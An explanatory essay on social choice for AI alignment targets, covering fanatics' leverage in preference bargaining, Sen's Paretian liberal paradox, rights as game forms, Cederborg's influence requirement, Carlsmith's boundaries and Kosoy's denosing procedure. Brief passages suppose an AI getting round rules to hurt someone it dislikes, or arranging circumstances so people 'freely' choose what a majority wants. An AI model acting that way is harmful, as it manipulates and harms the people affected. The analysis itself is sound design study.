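People who discuss the risks of AI sometimes repeat the claim that a tenth of people want to create a hell. It comes from a survey reported in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on movements that combine absolute certainty, hatred of outsiders and a willingness to use violence. The survey covered 1,084 people, and counted respondents only if they gave all three of these answers:

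- They agreed that people ought to create a hell if there isn't one, so that the wicked suffer terribly and without end.
- They chose "forever" when a separate question asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain.
- They said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

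The three conditions make it unlikely that many of these people were answering at random. The researchers had also removed almost two-thirds of the original 2,980 respondents, for reasons such as failing attention checks, and reported similar results without these checks. But the samples were small. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly over the six countries, a figure of 12 per cent for one country would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Agreeing with a statement in an online survey also has no consequences, and some of these people might refuse if an AI really offered to build the hell.

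The survey also asked about punishing evil people rather than everyone else, which makes a large difference to the arithmetic. Suppose 10 per cent of users would each condemn 1 per cent of humanity, and each picks different people. Any one person then has a 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, chance of being condemned by the lottery. If heaven is worth 1 and hell −100, the baseline is worth about 0.9 to an ordinary user, who would give up about a tenth of heaven's value to avoid the lottery. But a person whom all these users considered evil would face a 10 per cent chance of hell, making the baseline worth −9.1 to them. The people most at risk would be those whom many others already hate, such as members of a despised religion.

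Belief in hell is much more common than a wish to create one. In a 2020 survey by Lifeway Research, 56 per cent of Americans said that hell is a real place where certain people will be punished forever, and 26 per cent agreed that "even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation", up from 18 per cent in 2014 (Earls 2021). These answers are poor evidence of hostility. Someone who thinks that the smallest sin deserves damnation presumably thinks they deserve it too, and may hope that God forgives everyone.

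### Whether hostility survives reflection

Another reply is that CEV uses what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, rather than what they want now, and that fanatics would change their minds under those conditions. Arbital's examples support this. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, and believes kindness is the motive, might reconsider after seeing how much of the motive is bitterness.

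The essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* is similarly optimistic about dictators. Its author's best guess is that the vast majority of humans, including bad actors, would on reflection want a world full of happy and fulfilled beings. The author points out that Putin and Xi Jinping have friends, almost certainly love some people and wish them well, and share most humans' sense of beauty. However, the author admits to having no confident model of when such reflection turns out well.

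*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is less hopeful, because a fanatic treats doubt as evil and may endorse the same values after reflection. A comment on that essay distinguishes fanatics from "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason to make anyone suffer forever, and who would in principle be open to reflection and compromise. If this is right, the optimistic essay could be correct about most tyrants but wrong about fanatics, the group that matters here.

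Nobody has extrapolated anyone's wishes, so there is no direct evidence for either view. But the optimists need far more than a majority of fanatics to change their minds. If 10 per cent of people want to create a hell now, and reflection changes the minds of 99 in every 100 of them, 0.1 per cent of people would still want one, and they would be the most committed. A hell 999 times as bad as heaven is good would then bring everyone else's baseline down to zero.

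### Limits on how bad an outcome can count

If the fanatics' power comes from very large negative numbers, the AI could exclude those numbers by using *bounded* utility functions. These have a lowest possible value, so at some point making hell worse stops lowering anyone's score.

Bounding utility blocks Cederborg's most extreme case. Once the lesser punishment is almost as low on the heretics' scale as the maximum one, they have little reason to accept it as a compromise. But Yudkowsky's example also works with bounded utility. Any bounded utility function can be rescaled to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best without changing the preferences it describes. On that scale, hell is 0, heaven is 1, and nothing is 100/101, or about 0.9901. The random-dictator baseline is worth 0.99, still slightly worse than nothing.

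A much tighter bound would help more. If hell counted as only −1, then 1 per cent of fanatics would lower the baseline to 0.98, and everyone else would concede at most 2 per cent. But this utility function implies indifference between getting nothing and an even chance of heaven or hell, and few people would be indifferent. The AI could therefore protect most people from the fanatics only by misrepresenting how much they fear hell. Their real preferences might come to match this utility function if the AI could make heaven as good as hell is bad, but nobody knows whether it could.

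### Dropping the lottery, or allowing only improvements

The simplest fix is to tell the delegates that there will be no lottery. One per cent of voters could then no longer threaten anyone, but a united 51 per cent would again be certain to get whatever it wanted, which is the problem the lottery was meant to solve.

A second repair keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and no one worse off. The fanatics could not vote for hell, because it would make the people in it worse off. Cederborg objects that the delegates would have nothing to vote for, because among billions of people, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for someone.

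Whether he is right depends on what the AI compares each outcome with. If it uses the world as it would be had nobody built the AI, two people can be enough to rule out every outcome. One is a zealot who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and who would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty, whatever anyone offers him. The other is a heretic who would rather have no AI than one that punishes her. Any AI will either punish her or not, so one of them will always be worse off than if nobody had built it.

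This argument works only if there is a zealot who would refuse every offer, although one in eight billion is enough. An example from the debate over this proposal shows what happens if he would accept one. Ten people can share 20 cakes. Nine care only about their own cake, while the tenth resents each cake the others get as much as he enjoys one of his own. If the nine get one cake each and he gets eleven, he gains 11 − 9 = 2, so everyone is better off than with no cake. The rule against harming anyone allows this agreement, but it gives the hostile man more than half the cake. Without his resentment, they could all have had two.

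If the baseline is everyone's death, the zealot can object only if he would rather everyone died, including himself, than let heretics go unpunished. Fewer people would go that far. A random-dictator baseline also leaves room for agreement, but it no longer protects the victims. If that baseline is worth −9.01 to them, a punishment worth −9 is a Pareto improvement.

Cederborg's objection is strong when the baseline is a world without the AI, and weaker with other baselines. It is really an objection to unanimity, because a rule that nobody may end up worse off gives the most inflexible person a veto over everyone else.

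### Leaving the fanatics out

If a few people cause the trouble, the AI could leave them out of the bargain, but this would give up part of what makes CEV attractive. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that people who disagree about morality can still agree to extrapolate everyone's wishes, since Alice has no argument that would persuade Carol to use Alice's wishes instead of Bob's. Once the designers exclude someone, they have to explain why, and followers of rival faiths may each ask them to exclude the other.

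Excluding the worst offenders also leaves the next worst in a strong bargaining position. Suppose the designers remove everyone who would create a hell worth −100, but 1 per cent of the remaining users would inflict something worth −50. The baseline is then 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, so everyone else would still give up about half of heaven's value to avoid that baseline.

Kosoy considered using a general rule to exclude the most extreme users, but there is no agreed way to decide who is extreme. A rule that excluded people with unusual wishes would exclude a couple whose harmless tastes nobody else shares. It might also fail to exclude people who want to create a hell, since up to a quarter of respondents in some countries said they would create one.

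A rule that excluded people with very large numbers in their utility functions would exclude altruists as well as sadists. Someone who cares intensely about others' suffering might score any world with a hell in it at −1,000,000, even if she would never be among the victims. Under the random-dictator baseline, the fanatics could demand more from her than from almost anyone else, because she would give up so much to prevent a hell. Removing her from the bargain would stop them from extracting these concessions, but the bargain would also lose one of the few users who would object if the victims were newly created minds with no delegates.

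## Giving each person the final say over their own life

All of these bargaining rules count people's preferences about each other, so a couple whose tastes most people dislike can still lose what they have. An own-life veto would prevent this by giving each person the final say over their own life. But in 1970 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proved that even a minimal version of this veto conflicts with the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should not choose the one they all like less.

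### Sen's theorem

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, took up a common complaint that majority decision is illiberal. If you prefer pink walls at home to white ones, you should have them even if most people want yours to be white. Sen turned this idea into a condition on how society ranks outcomes. A person is *decisive* over two outcomes if society must rank them as that person does, whatever anyone else prefers. *Minimal liberalism* requires only that at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes.

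Sen's example has two characters, the Prude and the Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that British prosecutors had tried to suppress as obscene ten years earlier. He used three of the four possible outcomes, but the example also works with all four.

| Rank | The Lewd | The Prude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both read it | Neither reads it |
| 2 | Only the Prude reads it | Only the Prude reads it |
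| 3 | Only the Lewd reads it | Only the Lewd reads it |
| 4 | Neither reads it | Both read it |

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains the middle of the table, which looks odd at first. The Lewd wants to corrupt the Prude even more than he wants to enjoy the book himself. The Prude wants nobody to read it, but thinks it would do less damage if he read it than if the Lewd did.

Suppose each man is decisive over his own reading, and society also follows the Pareto principle. It then has to rank the outcomes as follows:

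1. "Only the Lewd" ranks above "neither". The two differ only in whether the Lewd reads the book, and he wants to.
2. "Neither" ranks above "only the Prude". The two differ only in whether the Prude reads the book, and he doesn't want to.
3. "Only the Prude" ranks above "only the Lewd", because both men prefer it.

These rankings form a cycle. Society also has to rank "both" below "only the Lewd", because the two differ only in whether the Prude reads the book, and he would rather not. Each of the four outcomes therefore ranks below another, so an AI that followed both principles could not choose any of them.

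The general proof uses the same trick. Suppose Kim is decisive over outcomes *x* and *y*, and Lee is decisive over another pair. A rule that works for every possible combination of preferences has to work for awkward ones too, and there is an awkward combination in each possible case:

- **The pairs have no outcome in common.** Lee's pair is *z* and *w*. Kim ranks the outcomes *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and Lee ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Everyone else also prefers *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*. Society has to put *x* above *y* for Kim, *y* above *z* because everyone agrees, *z* above *w* for Lee, and *w* above *x* because everyone agrees.
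- **The pairs share one outcome.** Lee's pair is *y* and *z*. Kim ranks the outcomes *z*, *x*, *y*, Lee ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and everyone else prefers *z* to *x*. Society has to put *x* above *y* for Kim, *y* above *z* for Lee, and *z* above *x* because everyone agrees.
- **The pairs are the same.** If Kim prefers *x* to *y* and Lee prefers *y* to *x*, society has to put each above the other.

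The circle in Sen's example arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. If each cared only about what he read himself, both would be happiest with "only the Lewd".

Alice and Bob, whose private utopias each contain something that repels the other, have the same problem. Each would rather keep their own thing whatever the other does, but both would rather give up both things than keep both. If each has the final say over their own world, Alice's preference puts "both keep theirs" above "only Alice gives hers up", and Bob's puts "only Alice gives hers up" above "both give theirs up". But they both prefer "both give theirs up" to "both keep theirs", so the ranking is circular. If each uses their veto, they end up with 7 each instead of 9. Kosoy wanted a settlement to leave as few Pareto improvements unused as possible, but a veto over one's own life that can't be traded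 would leave this one unused.

### Two people and two shirts

The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that people's rights can clash even if society ignores unanimous preferences. In his example, two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. A 1992 paper by Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura, reprinted in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (Suzumura, 2007), describes the two people as a conformist and a non-conformist.

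| Rank | The conformist | The non-conformist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both wear white | Conformist in blue, non-conformist in white |
| 2 | Both wear blue | Conformist in white, non-conformist in blue |
| 3 | Conformist in blue, non-conformist in white | Both wear white |
| 4 | Conformist in white, non-conformist in blue | Both wear blue |

Suppose a conformist wants to match a non-conformist's shirt, the non-conformist wants to differ, and each has the final say between any two outcomes that differ only in the colour of their own shirt. If both wear white, society must prefer the outcome in which the non-conformist switches to blue. It must then prefer that the conformist also switch to blue, then that the non-conformist switch back to white, and then that the conformist do the same, which returns society to the outcome in which both wear white.

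One of Gibbard's responses was to protect a choice only if the person wants it unconditionally. The conformist wants white only if the other person wears white, so society may overrule this preference, which removes the circle. But this doesn't help with Sen's example, because the Lewd wants to read the book whatever the Prude does, and the Prude wants to avoid reading it whatever the Lewd does. It also removes protection from some important wishes. Most people want to live with their partner only if their partner wants to live with them, so the rule could leave the couple in the opening case without a right to each other's company.

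### Rights that people can waive

Gibbard's other response was to let people give up a right when using it would backfire. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes such rights as alienable, meaning that each gives a person the final say unless that person waives it in specified circumstances.

The Prude has a right to put the book down, but if he does, the Lewd has a right to pick it up. The result would be "only the Lewd", which the Prude likes less than reading the book himself, so he waives his right. The Lewd has a right to read along with the Prude, but the Prude would then stop reading. That would leave the Lewd as the only reader, which the Lewd likes less than "only the Prude", so he waives his right too. "Only the Prude" is then the only outcome that no other outranks.

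Waivable rights give Alice and Bob their 9 each. They also change who bears the loss when many people object to a harmless practice. In the earlier bargaining example, Erin lost 6 from a ban on her practice, while each of her nine opponents gained 1. A majority could impose the ban without compensating her. If she had a veto she could sell, and people could transfer utility to each other one for one, each opponent could transfer 0.7 to her in exchange for the ban. She would receive 6.3 and lose 6, leaving her and each opponent 0.3 better off.

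But a market in vetoes encourages people to do things that others will pay them to stop. Someone with no interest in Erin's practice could threaten to take it up unless the nine paid them. This is a mild version of the leverage that people with hostile preferences have under a random-dictator baseline.

Sen doubted that the Prude and the Lewd would sign such a contract, and that anyone should enforce it if they did. A man can wish that his neighbour wouldn't read a book and still think it wrong to pay him not to. To enforce the contract, someone would have to check that the Prude was reading instead of staring at the page, and that the Lewd wasn't reading in secret. An AI could make these checks easily, but they would be just as intrusive.

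Relying on consent also requires an account of what counts as voluntary. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, objects that without one, a principle economists widely accept is ill-defined, namely that governments shouldn't stop adults from making voluntary contracts that don't harm others. Suppose a settlement leaves the gay couple with very little, and the majority offers them a comfortable life if they agree to separate. They might accept, but it isn't obvious that they would do so freely. If people can sell their veto, how well it protects them depends on whether they have enough other resources to refuse an offer.

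Karni objects that Gibbard's system conflicts with another of the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow placed on collective choice. In Sen's example, whether society respects the Prude's choice between "neither" and "only the Prude" depends on how people rank a third outcome, "only the Lewd". An AI using this system would therefore have to learn what everyone thought about many other outcomes before it could tell people which of their choices it would respect.

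Rights could also have built-in limits. Saari and Petron propose in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, among other things, that a person should have the final say only if their choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. This resembles Mill's harm principle and leads to the same dispute over what counts as harm, because a majority disgusted by someone's choice could call its disgust a strong externality.

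### Rights that fix part of the world

Nozick replied to Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which also contains his framework for utopia. He argued that rights settle some features of the world before society ranks outcomes, rather than determining the ranking. If I have a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and choose Massachusetts, outcomes in which I live in New York are ruled out. Society may then use any ranking it likes to make the choices that remain, if there are any.

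This prevents both circles. The Lewd reads the book, the Prude doesn't, and society has nothing left to rank. The conformist and the non-conformist each put on a shirt, and any combination is acceptable. It also fits an own-life veto well, because the AI never has to weigh the couple's relationship against the majority's disgust.

However, the Prude and the Lewd still get an outcome they both like less than "only the Prude". Nozick could let them trade their rights, but Sen's doubts about the contract would apply again.

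A second objection concerns people who can't make a choice themselves. Sen pointed out that people can have a right to something they don't directly control. A Hindu may have a right to a Hindu cremation, for example, but someone else has to carry it out. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura accept this, and suggest that in such cases another agent should do what the person would have chosen. An AI that arranged the future would constantly have to act for people in this way. Nozick's rights would then fix what the AI thinks people would have chosen as well as what they have chosen, so people's protection would depend on how well the AI understood them.

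### Rights as permitted moves in a game

Several other critics thought Sen had misdescribed liberty. In *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985), the economist Robert Sugden lists some of them, including Nozick and himself, and argues that Sen's 1983 defence of the theorem fails. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura used Gibbard's shirt example to show where they thought Sen had gone wrong.

Suppose neither person knows what the other will wear, and each avoids the choice that could lead to their worst outcome. The conformist's worst outcome is to wear white while the other wears blue, so the conformist picks blue. The non-conformist's worst outcome is for both to wear blue, so the non-conformist picks white. The conformist would have preferred both to wear white. If the conformist's right covers these two outcomes, society has violated it under Sen's definition, even though nobody interfered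 with the conformist's choice.

If a person were decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own shirt, they would also have far too much power. The conformist could then ensure that the two people never wore different colours, but a right to choose your own shirt doesn't include a right to match somebody else's.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura instead describe rights using a *game form*, an idea that Gärdenfors and Sugden had already applied to rights. A game form consists of:

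- a set of players
- the moves available to each player
- the possible outcomes
- a rule that gives one outcome for each combination of moves

A person's rights consist of the moves that person may make and the moves that others may not make. Preferences affect only which permitted moves people choose. In the shirt example, each player may wear a white or a blue shirt, so any of the four outcomes is consistent with both players' rights.

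This approach also covers rights that have little to do with what their holder wants. Suppose the state may not persecute a man for being a Hindu, but he wants it to execute him so that he becomes a martyr. The execution would still violate his right. An own-life veto that only enforced people's preferences would permit the execution, because he wouldn't use the veto. Anyone designing a settlement therefore has to decide whether some protections should apply even to people who don't want them.

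Game forms avoid the circle, but not the conflict between rights and the Pareto principle. Whatever the other does, the Lewd does better by reading and the Prude does better by not reading. If each follows his preference, only the Lewd reads the book, though both would have preferred that only the Prude read it. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura believe that this conflict arises under almost every plausible definition of rights.

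Philip Pettit defends a republican account of freedom, which concerns protection from other people's power to interfere as well as from actual interference. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that this account leads to a version of Sen's paradox. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung found that the paradox can also arise when people understand and describe the same events differently.

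Using game forms for an AI settlement also has a practical weakness, because someone has to write the rule that turns moves into outcomes. If the couple may each choose "live together" but the AI has placed them in different galaxies, their permitted moves get them nothing. An AI that could predict people's choices might also arrange their circumstances so that they freely chose what the majority wanted. A list of permitted moves therefore protects people only if they also have some control over the situations in which they choose.

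### Giving up unanimity

Sen drew a different lesson from his theorem. He thought the Pareto principle was the less defensible of the two conditions, because it counts a unanimous preference regardless of why people have it. Both men prefer "only the Prude" to "only the Lewd" solely because of their preferences about what the other man reads. If each considered only his own reading, both would prefer the reverse.

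In 1976 Sen proposed separating the preferences people have from those they want society to count. A *liberal*, in Sen's sense, wants society to count only the parts of his own ranking that are compatible with everybody's choices about their own lives. If society uses only the two men's own-life choices, "only the Lewd" comes first and "only the Prude" comes last. A liberal Lewd would still be delighted to see the Prude reading the book, but he wouldn't ask society to act on that preference. Society would then no longer count the preference for "only the Prude" as unanimous, and could choose "only the Lewd".

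Suzumura proves that a single liberal is enough to prevent the conflict, as long as people's rights don't already clash. Those rights do clash in Gibbard's example, so Sen's proposal doesn't help there.

If neither man is a liberal, society can avoid the circle only by ignoring something both of them want counted. Ignoring it seems reasonable when the Lewd's motive is to corrupt someone, but less so for Alice and Bob. They prefer giving up both repellent things only because of how each feels about the other's world. If either were a liberal in Sen's sense, they could lose an exchange that would benefit both and harm nobody. The two cases have the same structure, so anyone who wants to allow Alice and Bob's exchange but not the Prude and the Lewd's has to judge people's motives.

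The theorem matters more for small deals like these than for the settlement as a whole. Eight billion users will hardly ever agree unanimously, so own-life vetoes and unanimity would rarely conflict over a question that concerned everyone. They don't conflict in the opening case, because the couple object to the ban and it therefore lacks unanimous support. The couple's problem is that an AI might act on what nearly everyone else wants for them.

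### A say over what the AI wants

Thomas Cederborg thinks each person needs a say when the AI adopts its goals. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he argues from the position of Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the AI project. The AI will have preferences about Steve and will be very good at satisfying them. If it wants to hurt him, rules about what it may do won't reliably stop it, because a clever AI can find ways around them. Steve is vulnerable even if he isn't selfish, since the AI could target whatever he cares about. The AI's preferences about him therefore matter most to him, and if he has no influence over them, he has no reason to expect the AI to help him rather than hurt him.

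Cederborg concludes that a safe AI must give each person meaningful influence over which preferences it adopts about that person. He thinks this alone is not enough to make an AI safe.

He then argues that no AI that does what a group wants can meet this requirement. His proof uses the case of Dave, the knuckle-cracker whom everyone else wants to change. Even Dave agrees that the group's will is to stop the knuckle-cracking, and nobody has a view about whether an AI should obey the group. The proof has three steps:

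1. An AI that leaves Dave alone isn't doing what this group wants, under any reasonable definition.
2. An AI that changes Dave has adopted a preference about him over which he had no influence.
3. Every AI must either leave Dave alone or change him, so no AI can both do what the group wants and give each person influence over preferences about themselves.

Sen's theorem requires two people with rights and a preference that everyone shares. Cederborg's result requires only one person with a right, but it assumes that the AI will act on a preference that one member of the group rejects. The two results therefore apply to different designs. An AI that acted only on unanimous preferences would leave Dave alone, though it could still face Sen's problem of the Prude and the Lewd.

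An AI that followed the group would leave Dave alone only as long as everyone else cared more about people controlling their own lives than about his knuckles. Cederborg accepts that the two kinds of AI will sometimes act the same way, but doesn't think this makes them the same kind. If everyone cared only about cheesecake, an AI that followed the group would make as much cheesecake as possible, but it still wouldn't have been built to maximise cheesecake.

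The proof depends on two clear extremes, a single vote in eight billion, which isn't meaningful influence, and a veto, which is. Most real designs fall between them. Cederborg admits that some cases are unclear, and his requirement doesn't specify how much influence is enough. The argument does rule out any design in which other people's preferences about Dave can always outweigh his own because they outnumber him.

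Other safeguards don't replace the requirement. A Last Judge might reject a bad outcome, but it could fail, and people could add it to either kind of AI. It also wouldn't be enough to imagine how a wise person would think after long reflection and let that improved person decide how to combine everyone's wishes. Cederborg argues that this problem has no single correct answer for a cleverer mind to find. There are many reasonable ways to combine people's wishes, and some would be terrible for Steve.

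### When concern counts and consent doesn't

Cederborg has suggested a rule that might give Steve the influence he needs. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if the preference shows concern for his well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. Cederborg offers this rule as an example of a direction to explore, not a finished proposal.

| Preference about Steve | Concern for his well-being? | Would he approve? | Result |
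|---|---|---|---|
| A fanatic wants him to suffer for his heresy | No | No | Ignored |
| A friend wants him to recover from an illness | Yes | Yes | Counts |
| A rival wants to beat him at chess | No | Yes | Counts |
| A believer wants to separate him from his boyfriend to save his soul | Yes | No | Counts |

The first row is a large improvement on the random-dictator baseline. The AI ignores what the fanatics want for Steve, so their delegates can't threaten him with it and he has no reason to offer them anything.

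The last row shows that the rule doesn't protect Steve from people who sincerely want to help him. Dave has the same problem. Suppose everyone else wants him to stop cracking his knuckles because they believe it will damage his joints. Their preferences are based on concern for his well-being, so they count whether or not he approves. Billions of people then outweigh him, and the AI changes him. Cederborg used this same result to argue against group AIs, except that here the majority means well. Even the fanatic's preference could count if he sincerely believed that a long punishment would purify Steve.

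Correcting people's factual mistakes would help in some cases. If knuckle-cracking is harmless, people who knew that would stop worrying that Dave was damaging his joints. But the believer may not be mistaken about any fact that an AI could check, and people can know everything about Steve's life and still disagree with him about what is good for him.

We could instead remove the part of the rule about concern and count only preferences that Steve approves of. This would stop the believer, and it comes closest to a real veto over one's own life. But it is hard to apply to people who can't yet judge for themselves. Yudkowsky's six-month-old doesn't approve of growing up, and has no idea what it would mean. Parents' wishes for their baby would count only if the AI could work out what the baby would approve of, and the answer depends on whether it asks the baby or the adult the baby could become.

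A compromise would be to count concern for Steve only if it aims at what he regards as his well-being. The AI would then count the concern of the friend who wants him to recover, but not the believer's. A mother could ask the AI to make her grown daughter happy by the daughter's own standards, but not to make her leave her band. This seems to be the best version of the rule for adults, though infants would still need separate treatment.

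The approval also has to come from Steve as he is now. After an AI has changed him, he might be glad to be rid of the habit, and would then approve of the preference that led to the change. If later approval were enough, the AI could justify almost any alteration by making the altered person like it.

### Boundaries

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also wants to protect people from others' plans for them, but he looks at where a preference applies instead of what motivates it. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he imagines dividing the world into regions that belong to different people. A person's region includes their property, their body, and the parts of their life that are their own business. A *meddling preference* is a preference about what someone else does within their own region.

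Carlsmith's main example is a group of humans who like paperclips. They are law-abiding, kind and cooperative, but they spend their money filling their garages with boxes of paperclips. Most people would consider this a waste. Carlsmith argues that a liberal society should tolerate it, as it tolerates noise music, stamp-collecting, Mormonism and men having sex with other men. He thinks decent people give some weight to what others want simply because they want it, and don't take over their neighbours' gardens as soon as they have the power.

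He also gives a reason to limit coercion that doesn't depend on people liking their neighbours. The more differences in values people accept as grounds for coercion, the more coercion there will be, unless everyone comes to share the same values. So a society that wants both peace and diversity has to accept few such grounds.

Boundaries protect people from sincere paternalists better than Cederborg's rule does. The believer's concern for Steve's soul gives him no authority over Steve's home, and Dave's knuckles are inside his own boundary whether the crowd is disgusted or worried. Boundaries also let people trade by consent, so Alice and Bob can each give up something in their own world if the other does the same. The Prude and the Lewd could make their deal too, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't remove Sen's objections to it.

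Boundaries also help with a problem in Cederborg's requirement, which could let torturers claim a say over any wish to stop them. Carlsmith allows intervention because nobody may torture anyone, even in private in their own home. He observes that when liberals cross a boundary, they often do so to stop a worse violation inside it, such as a parent abusing a child. On this view, the victim's boundary explains why the victim's wishes matter more than the torturer's.

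But people still have to agree on where the boundaries are. Carlsmith mentions disputes about how far parents may control their children's lives, whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and when a government may tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor staple-makers. He doesn't claim that liberalism is neutral between all possible values, or that its best version is already known. Shared boundaries make disputes easier to settle, but some people may reject the boundaries themselves. For example, someone who believes that sexual morality belongs to the whole community may reject a boundary that leaves a couple to decide what happens in their own bedroom.

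Boundaries also don't settle who gets resources that nobody owns yet. Carlsmith imagines the paperclip-lovers becoming the most powerful group by honest means and turning most of the universe into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a large and secure region. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes competing for unclaimed territory from invading someone else's, and thinks only invasion justifies the kind of force people use against an aggressor.

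Cederborg's argument about clever AIs raises a harder problem for boundaries. A boundary limits what an AI may do to Steve, but doesn't change its goals for him. Suppose Steve loves a stretch of wild coast that belongs to nobody, and the AI has adopted other people's wish to see him miserable. It could destroy the coast to hurt him without crossing his boundary or anyone else's.

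## Setting aside preferences about others before bargaining

Kosoy's revised procedure is meant to protect people's own lives without first settling where every boundary lies. The AI works out two bargains. In the first, it ignores what users want for each other, so each user has a say only over their own experiences and over things that nobody experiences. In the second, it counts all of their preferences, but nobody has to accept less than the first bargain gave them. Kosoy called setting aside preferences about others *denosing*, after "nosy preferences". Sen had used the word "nosey" in 1970, when he defended people's freedom to sleep on their belly even if a majority were "nosey enough to feel that you must sleep on your back".

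### How denosing changes a utility function

Kosoy describes an outcome by listing every user's experiences and then everything else that users care about. Let *x*ᵢ stand for the experiences of user *i*, which include what that user does as well as what they perceive. Let *x*₋ᵢ stand for the experiences of all the other users, and *y* for whatever no user can observe directly, such as a forest on a planet that nobody visits. User *i*'s utility function *u*ᵢ gives a number to each combination of these. Denosing replaces it with a new function, *D*ᵢ*u*ᵢ:

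(*D*ᵢ*u*ᵢ)(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = the maximum, over all *x*′, of *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*)

Here *x*′ ranges over every possible set of experiences for the other users. To score an outcome for user *i*, the AI keeps user *i*'s own experiences and the unobserved things as they are. It then uses the score that user *i* would give if everyone else's experiences were whatever user *i* would most like them to be.

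Suppose Hana has a good life, which she values at 6. She would gain 1 if her neighbour, who is also a user, converted to her religion, and 3 if a forest that nobody visits survived.

| Neighbour | Forest | Original score | Denosed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts | Survives | 10 | 10 |
| Doesn't convert | Survives | 9 | 10 |
| Converts | Destroyed | 7 | 7 |
| Doesn't convert | Destroyed | 6 | 7 |

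After denosing, the neighbour's religion no longer affects Hana's score, but the forest still does. Denosing removes preferences about others regardless of her motives, so it would also have removed a wish for her neighbour to recover from an illness.

### The two bargains

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The AI denoses every user's utility function.
2. It works out a bargain between the users on the denosed functions, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. The result may be a lottery over outcomes.
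3. It calculates how much each user would value this result under their original utility function. These numbers become the new disagreement point.
4. It works out another bargain from that point, this time on the original functions, and carries out the result.

Dworkin and Chang wanted to exclude preferences about others permanently, but Kosoy only postpones them to a second bargain. If Hana would give up part of her share of the universe to help her sick neighbour, and the neighbour would accept, the second bargain can include the gift.

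The first bargain greatly improves the position of people others want to hurt. In an earlier example, a million people each slightly preferred that the AI mistreat a hated man, and the Nash solution gave him about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a decent life. After denosing, the million are equally satisfied whether or not the AI mistreats him, because each person's satisfaction is calculated as if the man were already suffering. Only his own preference then affects how he is treated, so the first bargain leaves him alone. In the second bargain, he can refuse any mistreatment unless he gets something he values more in return. A fanatic who wants every other user in hell loses his leverage for the same reason.

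This protection weakens a promise that Kosoy could make when she proposed a single bargain, that every user would get an outcome at least as good as death by that user's own preferences. With two bargains, the promise no longer covers someone whose strongest preferences are about other users. A zealot who would rather everyone died than let heretics go unpunished could have blocked a single bargain. With two, his wish does not count in the first, and the second starts from a world that he considers worse than death. The protection seems worth that loss, and it helps to explain why Kosoy thought this procedure had much less need to exclude extreme users.

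She specified that the first bargain starts from everyone's death, but not whether death gets its original score or its denosed one, which could matter to kind people. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10 star systems, each worth 1 to its owner, and Alice also gains 5 if Bob is cheerful. Denosing gives her those 5 points whatever happens to Bob. If death counts as 0 for her, she seems to have gained 5 before receiving anything, and the Nash solution gives her only 2.5 systems and Bob 7.5. If the AI also denoses her score for death, the imaginary 5 points cancel out and each gets 5 systems. Denosing both scores seems better, because otherwise Alice loses half her share for caring about Bob.

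### The ten people again

In the earlier example of ten people, Erin wanted to follow a practice that the other nine preferred not to happen anywhere. The single Nash bargain permitted it with 40 per cent probability, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargain with probability 6/7 (about 86 per cent).

| Stage and outcome | Each of the nine | Erin |
|---|---|---|
| First bargain, practice permitted | 10 | 10 |
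| First bargain, practice banned | 10 | 4 |
| Second bargain, practice permitted | 9 | 10 |
| Second bargain, practice banned without payment | 10 | 4 |
| Second bargain, practice banned with payment | 9.3 | 10.3 |

In the first bargain, the nine score 10 whatever Erin does, so either solution permits the practice with certainty. Under the original utility functions, permitting it is worth 9 to each of the nine and 10 to Erin, and these values become the new disagreement point. If the ten have nothing to trade, the second bargain changes nothing, because even a small chance of a ban would leave Erin with less than 10. She therefore has an own-life veto, which neither solution gave her in a single bargain.

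If people can transfer utility to each other one for one, the second bargain results in the same trade that Gibbard's waivable rights would allow. Each of the nine transfers 0.7 to Erin in exchange for her stopping, which divides the surplus of 3 (their total gain of 9 minus her loss of 6) equally among all ten.

With payments, the second bargain always ends at the outcome with the highest total utility. Erin's veto therefore determines only who bears the loss if the practice ends, not whether it ends. If there were five opponents instead of nine, they would gain 5 from a ban, too little to compensate her, and the practice would continue. Eight billion opponents could compensate her even if each felt only very mild distaste, and the practice would end.

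### Selling a veto

The argument for allowing such sales is that everyone involved prefers the result. If the AI refused to carry out the trade, it would leave Erin with 10 instead of 10.3 and the others with 9 instead of 9.3, to protect a freedom she would rather sell. Basu stresses that a market economy depends heavily on freedom of contract, and notes that Americans have often regarded the Fourteenth Amendment as protecting it.

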